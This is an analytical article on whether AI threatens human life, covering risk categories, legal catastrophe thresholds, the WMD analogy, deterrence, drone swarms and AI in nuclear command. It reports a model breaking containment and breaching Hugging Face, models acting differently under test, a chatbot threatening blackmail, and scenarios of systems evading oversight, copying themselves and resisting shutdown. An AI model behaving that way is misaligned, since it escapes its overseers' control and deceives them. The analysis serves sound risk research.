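# Whether AI is a security threat to human life: the risks distinguished and how the claim is assessed

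## What the claim means and which risks it covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that perform tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing text or program code. Scientists, AI companies and governments disagree about whether such systems threaten human life. The best-known expression of the worry is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis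 of Google DeepMind.

The signatories committed themselves to little. They gave no probability, described no mechanism and set no date. They also compared priorities rather than dangers, which is a weaker claim, because a government may reasonably give an unlikely, neglected disaster the same priority as a likelier one that thousands of people already work on. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that they hoped to open up discussion and that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

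Pandemics and nuclear wars need not kill everyone, however. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people without causing human extinction. The signatories were writing about extinction but compared it with disasters that cause mass death, and the everyday phrase "a threat to human life" is broader still.

### Some deaths, mass death and extinction

Someone who calls AI a threat to human life may mean that it contributes to some deaths, could cause mass deaths, or could end humanity, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

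The claim that AI contributes to some deaths is the easiest of these to support, because a single well-established case would make it true, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research on general-purpose AI, initiated by governments and involving over 100 independent experts. It notes press accounts of isolated suicides and psychoses linked to chatbot use, but finds no clear evidence that using a chatbot causes any particular mental health condition. It also cites platform data showing that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever software they use, so a list of cases cannot establish how many of them would otherwise have lived.

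Mass death also requires a mechanism that multiplies the harm, such as a contagious pathogen or the failure of a power grid. A thousand separate deaths involving chatbots would be a grave public health problem, but they would provide no evidence on whether an AI model can help someone culture a virus. The relevant evidence for mass death concerns weapons, infrastructure and the obstacles that have so far kept most people from building those weapons or attacking that infrastructure.

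A disaster could cause mass death without coming close to causing extinction. The world has a little over eight billion people, so a disaster that killed a million would kill about one person in 8,000. To end humanity, a disaster would also have to reach remote islands, polar stations and submarines, and keep killing while survivors took countermeasures. Proof that AI could help start an epidemic would therefore provide little evidence that it could cause extinction. AI-assisted epidemics could still be dangerous even if no epidemic could kill everyone.

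### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. In misuse, people cause harm on purpose with the help of an AI system; their examples run from fraud with cloned voices, through cyberattacks, to help with biological and chemical weapons. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way although nobody wished for the harm, as when it invents a fact or writes faulty code. Systemic harm arises from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The examples there are lost jobs and the weakening of people's own judgement when they lean on automated advice. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

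Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human instructions or interests and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. The grouping makes sense because nobody intends any of these outcomes, but it hides an important difference. People deal with an ordinary malfunction by noticing the error and correcting it or switching the system off, whereas loss of control means that this remedy has failed. The many known cases of chatbots making things up are therefore poor evidence that people will lose control of AI, and a fall in the rate of such errors would be poor evidence that they will not.

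Loss of control overlaps with the other risk categories, which are not meant to be exhaustive or mutually exclusive. For example, a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems deserve fewer restrictions. That would be both misuse and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer exercise meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control fits better under systemic harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same distinction and also separates intentional from unintentional loss of control.

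Researchers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner for whom the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions is technically an instance. Earlier writers on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either under human control or not. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for severe scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Death is only one possible outcome even in these scenarios. They list both humanity's extinction and its "marginalisation", in which people would be pushed aside by AI systems but still alive, among the worst outcomes that some experts take seriously.

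The usual suspected cause of active loss of control is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise by accident, as in a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching that spot and collecting the coin equally, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

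### When harm comes and who causes it

Risks from AI can be classified by when the harm would occur (near-term or long-run) and by what would cause it (misuse or loss of control). Either cause could produce harm in either period. People often draw both distinctions in public argument but tend to conflate them, treating misuse as the practical worry of the present and loss of control as speculation about the far future.

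This habit most often leaves out near-term loss of control. Yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions a case from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case counts as loss of control in the broad sense, but in Bengio and colleagues' narrower sense it would count only if restoring control had been impossible or ruinously expensive.

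| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Near term** | A few people without specialist training use a current model to plan the making of a biological weapon | A model breaks out of containment and enters another company's systems, as in July 2026 |
| **Long run** | A state directs far more capable systems to design weapons against which no defence exists | Far more capable, misaligned systems evade oversight, copy themselves to new machines and resist shutdown |

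Which countermeasures make sense depends largely on the cause of the harm. Checking customers' identities can keep a dangerous model away from a would-be poisoner, this year or in twenty years, but it does nothing about a misaligned model that its developer is running in-house.

Speakers also use "near-term" in two senses, for risks that are close in time and for risks that are well documented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates emerging risks that are already causing documented harms from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. This divides risks by evidence, so a danger in the second group may still be close in time. The report drew on work published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for severe loss of control, while the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that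 pace, the length grows more than tenfold in two years, so a risk may become close in time well before anyone has documented a death from it.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

In security work, "threat" has a more definite meaning than in ordinary speech. One definition in the petroleum industry's standard for security risk assessment, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Threat*, is the capability and intent to take actions that would damage important assets. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, describes cyber adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting, and counts opportunity as part of capability, along with resources, skill and knowledge. Other analysts list opportunity separately because, as a practitioner writing in the trade publication SecurityWeek points out, it is the part a defender controls. A householder, for example, can shut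 a window but can do little about a burglar's tools or wish to steal.

The scheme fits misuse without adjustment. A person or group has the intent, the AI system adds to their capability, and an analyst can ask, as usual, who wants to do harm and what obstacles they face. Loss of control is harder to fit, because only the system itself could have the intent.

Analysts infer a person's intent from declared aims, past conduct and interests, but all three are doubtful guides to an AI model. Bengio and colleagues report that an early version of one leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The message would be evidence of hostile intent if a person had sent it, but a language model produces text on the pattern of what people have written, so it is mainly evidence that the training did not work as the developers wished. Bengio and colleagues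 consider it unclear whether such outputs foreshadow anything worse. Past conduct is also an uncertain guide, since some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. The agent in the coin experiment had no hostile aim, yet a system with the same defect could do great damage if it controlled something important, without anything a court would recognise as intent.

An AI system can be a threat even if it wants nothing, just as a weak dam is a threat to the people who live below it. Its lack of desires would be a fair argument that it isn't malicious, but wouldn't show that it is safe. It is also a mistake to treat every menacing output as evidence of a plan.

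Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing intent with "propensity", meaning a system's tendency to use its capabilities in harmful ways, regardless of what is going on inside it. Researchers can estimate a propensity by counting how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions. In their account, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that allows it. The deployment environment corresponds closely to opportunity, and they divide it into the importance of the processes a system is involved in, the channels through which it can act, and the actions people have authorised it to take. A customer-service chatbot has little opportunity by any of these measures, while a system that can rent cloud computers and run its own code has much more.

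*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) keeps the human vocabulary. It starts from criminological theories that harmful behaviour arises when motive, capability and weak control coincide, and divides "misaligned motive" into curiosity beyond the authorised scope, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth). The list is a useful guide to what one might test for, but it is less convincing as an account of motive. Sycophancy, for instance, can result from training that rewards answers people like, and calling it a motive adds little to that explanation. The framework also replaces weak control, which concerns a system's surroundings, with the model's own ability to evade monitoring. An assessor who relied on the framework alone could overlook the case in which a mediocre system does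 harm because nobody is monitoring it.

### Uplift, marginal risk and threat models

Most evidence about misuse concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as the internet. Suppose 100 people try to assemble a difficult wardrobe with the printed manual and 40 succeed, while 60 of another 100 succeed with the manual and a chatbot. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If the comparison group had not been given the manual, the measured uplift from the same chatbot would have been much larger, so the choice of comparison matters as much as the result.

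Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. If four shops in a town already sell kitchen knives, a fifth adds almost no risk, even though the knives are dangerous. A model can give a great deal of uplift and still add little risk if nobody with bad intentions attempts the task, or if the step it helps with was never the obstacle.

The phrase "without it" can be read in more than one way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose, and reports that some companies state their tolerance for risk in these terms. Under that definition, the baseline includes the latest rival model. If each of ten successive models raised the yearly chance of some kind of attack by 5% over its predecessor, every release would look minor, but the chance after the tenth would be 63% higher than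 at the start. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, sets a firmer baseline. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law exempts information only if the public can already obtain it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot argue that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same answer.

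A threat model sets out the specific steps by which an actor or system could cause a specific harm. Parents childproofing a kitchen make one when they picture a toddler pushing a chair to the counter, climbing up, opening the cupboard and drinking the bleach. Once they have listed the steps, they can ask how likely each one is and which is easiest to block. The method works even though the toddler means no harm, so it suits loss of control as well as misuse. So far, researchers have used it more to study misuse. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

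### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Laws and studies often use the term "catastrophic" risk, but they differ widely in how many deaths or how much damage an event must cause to count as catastrophic. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the number at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

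New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), uses California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

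Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a very different scale in their survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They called an outcome catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

| | People | Money | Scope |
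|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident, by one of three listed routes |
| Survey by Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion in financial loss | Any route, over five years |

An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under either state's law. On the survey's five-point scale, it would be "substantial" (1 to 99 casualties), which is two levels below a catastrophe. The level between them, "severe", extends up to a million deaths. Both thresholds for a catastrophe are far below extinction.

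The statutes also cover less than their low thresholds suggest. Their definition requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to have carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or to have evaded the control of its developer or user. It therefore covers misuse and active loss of control, but not harm that builds up over many incidents, such as fifty-one suicides in separate households or the slow surrender of decisions to machines. It also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes much military use. The threshold for reporting is far lower, since developers must notify the state when loss of control of a frontier model causes the death or bodily injury of even one person.

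The legal definition sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars, which works out to 20 million dollars per person. The survey sets its threshold at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, which is 100,000 dollars per death. Relative to deaths, a financial loss therefore counts as a catastrophe far more easily in the survey than in law. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that respondents may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. One expert could have imagined an engineered epidemic and another a 200-billion-dollar financial crash with no deaths, and both could have entered the same probability of catastrophe.

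## Whether AI is comparable to weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and any weapon of comparable destructive effect. People who compare AI with them are arguing by analogy, and the argument is easier to assess once its steps are explicit:

1. Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people, and governments therefore place them under exceptional controls.
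2. Advanced AI resembles these weapons in the relevant respects.
3. So advanced AI can also kill very large numbers of people, and governments should control it in similar ways.

The conclusion combines a claim about danger with a claim about policy. The claim about danger depends on AI being similar to weapons of mass destruction in destructive power. That similarity is in dispute, so anyone who assumes it in step 2 begs the question. The claim about policy is easier to defend, because if other evidence shows that AI could kill on this scale, the history of nuclear weapons may help governments choose their controls. Critics and defenders of the comparison often misunderstand each other because one side is thinking of danger and the other of policy.

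### The United Nations definition

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction comes from the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1948. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission listed the four existing kinds and included any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. To qualify, anything new therefore has to be a weapon and about as destructive as those listed.

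An AI model by itself is not a weapon. It produces text, program code or control signals, and these kill nobody unless a person or a machine acts on them. It may well help people make weapons, but the definition does not cover the means of making them. A centrifuge for enriching uranium is not a weapon of mass destruction, although governments control centrifuges strictly because of what they help to make. A swarm of armed drones under AI control would be a weapon, and whether it counted as a weapon of mass destruction would depend on how many people it could kill. Loss of control over an AI system fits the definition worst, because a weapon is something that somebody uses, and in this case nobody would be using the system to do harm.

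Time's *ARMAMENTS* reported that the commission also had a looser definition before it, proposed by Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, which covered "any instrument or invention" able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. AI is an invention, so whether it met this definition would depend only on how much destruction it could cause. But a large dam above a city would arguably qualify too, which is a fair reason to prefer a definition limited to weapons.

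American officials who deal with these weapons have tended to treat AI as a tool for building or detecting them. A State Department advisory board concluded that AI would probably lower the barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons, but could also help the United States detect hostile nuclear programmes, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* reports that the office has also considered whether adversaries or terrorists could use AI to build such weapons. Researchers have begun to use controlled trials of biological tasks to study how much AI actually helps people.

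### The case for the comparison

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a report on AI risks from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm consulted more than 200 people in government, industry and research. The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), warned that progress in AI was creating entirely new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks. "WMD-enabling" fits misuse, where someone uses a model to help build a weapon. "WMD-like" is vaguer and could cover any AI system that did comparable damage in another way, including one that had escaped its developer's control.

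Neither label means that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, but the headline of Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* announced new categories of such weapons. The commissioned report carries a disclaimer that its views are not the State Department's, so this was not a government finding. The interviews are mainly evidence of what well-placed people feared in 2023. The report calls the timescale and degree of the risk highly uncertain. It bases its case for a wide margin of safety on how severe and irreversible the worst outcomes would be.

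Harris and colleagues also borrow the measure of "breakout time" from nuclear diplomacy, where it means how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, they define it as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current best. As an example, they give a set of rules that would keep breakout time at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The measure makes sense for an actor who has to start from scratch, but breakout time is close to zero for one who steals a finished model or downloads an equivalent that another developer has published.

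In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, take the comparison much further. They consider electricity and the printing press poor comparisons for AI because neither conveys its implications for national security. They consider nuclear, chemical and biological technologies closer because these also add to a nation's power and could cause mass destruction.

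Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about deterrence concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one country races to build it and keeps control of the system, that country may gain weapons that let it dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do so fairly easily, because spies can tamper with training data, hackers can disrupt a data centre's cooling, and, as a last resort, missiles can destroy the building. They argue that states, knowing this, would not try to build superintelligence. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

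Terrorists are harder to deter than states, so for them *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes non-proliferation, which means stopping dangerous technology from spreading. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Developers would guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) like weapons secrets. They would also make their models refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. The uranium comparison depends on the claim that computing power largely determines what a model can do. In support, the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks.

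Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, however, in when a state must act. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike before any harm has occurred, based on an intelligence estimate that a rival's project has become too dangerous. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a closer precedent, and the MAIM proposal itself cites it as a model for covert sabotage. A rival must also take the prospect of superintelligence seriously before it will sabotage anything. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the counterpoint that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans about how far large language models will lead.

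### Where the comparison strains

| | Nuclear warhead | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | None | Uses across most of the economy |
| Copying | Each warhead needs its own fissile material | A finished model copies like any other file |
| Counting | Warheads and launchers are physical objects | Inspectors could count chips, but not copies or capabilities |
| Route to harm | The explosion kills | Harm passes through a pathogen, a cyberattack, a drone or somebody's decision |
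| Human decision | Somebody has to launch it | An AI agent may act without instructions |

The main reason to think an AI model is less dangerous than a warhead is that it causes harm indirectly. If an attacker who has obtained a model must still complete five steps to carry out a biological attack, and each step has a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of attempts would succeed. Defenders could also intervene at every step. But an indirect danger can still be serious. If AI raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, about 17% of attempts would succeed, more than five times as many.

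In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the comparison on broader grounds. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that it has no scarce ingredient governments could withhold. They also argue that AI's strategic value depends on how capable the model is, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They concede that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but point out that having more people with physics doctorates does too, and governments don't regulate doctorates like weapons.

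The remark about doctorates is less persuasive than the rest. Training a physicist takes years, and a physicist can refuse to help or report a suspicious request to the police. A model can serve thousands of users at once, and its safeguards may fail or be absent. The point about civilian value is much stronger. A government could scrap every warhead without closing a hospital or a factory, but if it restricted AI as tightly as plutonium, it would lose benefits in medical research, software and many other areas. AI's civilian value doesn't make it any less deadly, but these losses would make tight controls unpopular.

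AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons because models can be copied. Klyman and Piliero note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that intelligence agencies can fairly easily detect reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. But once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that chips, at least, are physical. A handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their production, and governments could license sales, inspect data centres and require chips to report their location. Kahn and Horowitz reply that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that the dominance of these companies is temporary, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Both sides are partly right,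 because chip controls affect some users more than others. A shortage of chips limits who can train a frontier model or run thousands of copies of one, but it does little to hinder a person who needs a few good answers from an existing model. Chip controls therefore suit competition between states better than terrorism. This is a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes them chiefly as a way to restrain terrorists and small rogue states.

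Governments that cannot measure a rival's strength tend to imagine the worst. Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, recalls in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though neither existed. AI is harder to measure than bombers or missiles, because specialists dispute what benchmarks measure and nobody knows how scores would translate to a battlefield. Singer also finds that policymakers treat falling behind in AI as total defeat, although China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. If Kahn and Horowitz are right that AI's value is a matter of degree, these policymakers are mistaken, but their belief could still lead them to start a war.

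AI could be worse than a warhead in one respect, because a warhead stays where it is stored, whereas AI agents have already acted beyond their instructions, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. That breach killed nobody and isn't evidence about whether AI could kill on a large scale. But it shows that arms control would address only part of the problem, since arms control works on the people who decide to build or use a weapon. Deterrence also doesn't work on a system that the threat of loss doesn't influence.

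Other critics object to the type of catastrophe the comparison suggests. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, accepts that AI demands urgent policy responses but rejects the likeness to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It offers nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a better parallel, and warns against the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. This parallel allows for harm that is slow and indirect but still severe, since a nuclear winter could starve people far from any explosion.

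*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the critics. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many uses of the analogy do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. For instance, the analogy supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. It also provides examples of policies that failed. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled atomic technology, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A plan for AI that froze one country's lead could fail in the same way.

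Hatz defends the analogy well as a source of policy ideas, though her method somewhat favours her conclusion. She included only works that already used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and people who thought the comparison pointless would seldom have written one. Her defence also does not bear on how dangerous AI is, since diplomats can learn from the Baruch Plan whether or not AI ever kills anyone. Nor does the analogy settle which policy to adopt. Donald Trump and the US Department of Energy have called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*, and they use the parallel to encourage that development.

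### Swarms of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, are the most likely candidates for the UN's clause on future weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined them in a study of whether military AI could cause or contribute to a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at one million deaths, occurring within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are worrying but unlikely to reach that threshold in the near term, because production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction.

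As a rough calculation, if each drone could kill one person and one in four reached its target, killing a million people would take four million drones, along with the people and vehicles to launch them in several parts of the world. A state with nuclear weapons could kill as many people with a few of them. The comparison is different for a buyer who cannot get nuclear weapons, and it would change for everyone if drones became much cheaper. It therefore depends on present costs and is not a permanent reason to rule out swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

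The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of the scale AI-assisted warfare has reached. Singer reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to track and sort them. This figure is not an upper limit, because commanders were not trying to kill as many people as possible. But the American military is one of the best equipped in the world, and the weapons it used were far more powerful than small drones.

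Drone swarms may matter more in battle than as weapons for mass killing. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 autonomous fighter jets, even though the jets could kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. The figures fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500. Under this law, nine times the quality makes up for only three times the numbers, so the jets would have beaten 890 drones.

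Such a result gives armed forces a reason to buy in bulk. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) therefore lists mass among the qualities the US military should seek from AI. However, the model covers combat between two armed forces and cannot be used to estimate how many civilians a swarm could kill. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that a shift to swarming warfare would probably come over the next several decades.

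### AI in nuclear command and early warning

Maas and colleagues see a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe where AI and nuclear weapons interact. Nuclear weapons can already kill millions of people, and AI would only have to contribute to their use. They outline six ways in which AI used within, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

Early warning is the most familiar case because automation has already failed there. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American attack, and the officer watching it, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had misread sunlight glinting off cloud tops (World Economic Forum, 2018). Today's systems are still semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information as the United States modernises its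 nuclear command. A better system might have recognised the clouds, but its remaining errors might be more convincing to officers who had learned to trust it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their earlier view that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, because the integration has begun and the safety frameworks for managing it do not yet exist.

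Public debate has focused more on whether AI might decide to launch nuclear weapons. In simulated crises run by researchers at King's College London, language models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer does not dispute the result but argues that it matters little, because no government will let a model make that decision. A US law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer gives more weight to politics, arguing that elected leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

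The legal barriers are weaker than the political ones. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The political barriers are also incomplete, because a leader might want to give up the launch decision to make a threat believable. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if its leaders died, and under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator.

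In an experiment summarised in Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave over 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some were told that people would decide on the strike, and others that an automated system would. With the automated threat, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, and the estimate for MPs is much less precise than the one for the public because so few took part. Still, the experiment suggests that a government could gain something from automating a threat, or from pretending to.

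AI could also increase the danger of nuclear war without being involved in launch decisions. Singer warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut the time leaders have to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Much of that reduction comes from flight paths that evade detection, so AI accounts for only part of it. A RAND report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) discusses AI that finds hidden missile launchers. A country that expects to lose its launchers in a first strike has a reason to build more of them or use them early. The system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to have this effect, and it might be more dangerous if it nearly works than if it fully works.

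Whether AI will make hidden weapons easier to find is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that it could expose submarines and mobile launchers, but also that it could create confusion as a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist uses the same phrase to draw the opposite conclusion. If AI improves deception more than detection, he argues, nuclear deterrence would survive because attackers could never be sure of destroying every launcher.

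### Whether AI could cause a major war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organisation, consider whether AI could cause a major war. In four of their six pathways, AI changes what leaders stand to gain or lose. It might give a state an advantage worth exploiting, tempt a rival to attack before that advantage arrives, reduce the losses a state would suffer from aggression, or cause so much upheaval at home that leaders look for an enemy abroad. In the other two, an AI system takes military action that nobody intended, or gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

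They judge all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders have usually managed crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight add protection. A different RAND study, quoted in The Sociable, found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction by helping to start a nuclear war.

This reasoning from past restraint is sound as long as AI does not weaken the sources of that restraint. It might weaken one of them, nuclear deterrence, if Geist is wrong about deception. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage, backed if necessary by strikes on data centres, to keep rival powers in check. However, the RAND researchers list this kind of preventive attack, meant to stop a rival gaining an advantage, as a possible cause of war.

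## Theoretical studies of whether AI could or would kill on a vast scale

Whether an AI system could kill everyone and whether it would try are separate questions, because a system might have either the means or a reason without the other. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025, found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The study deals only with whether AI could cause extinction.

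### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tried to refute it using three dangers that many people think could end the species: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. A scenario had to kill every human being to count as a refutation, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

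A single counterexample would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but failing to find one in three cases doesn't prove it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario can be alarming without being conclusive.

Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would still raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. These limits are physical, so they apply however intelligent the AI is.

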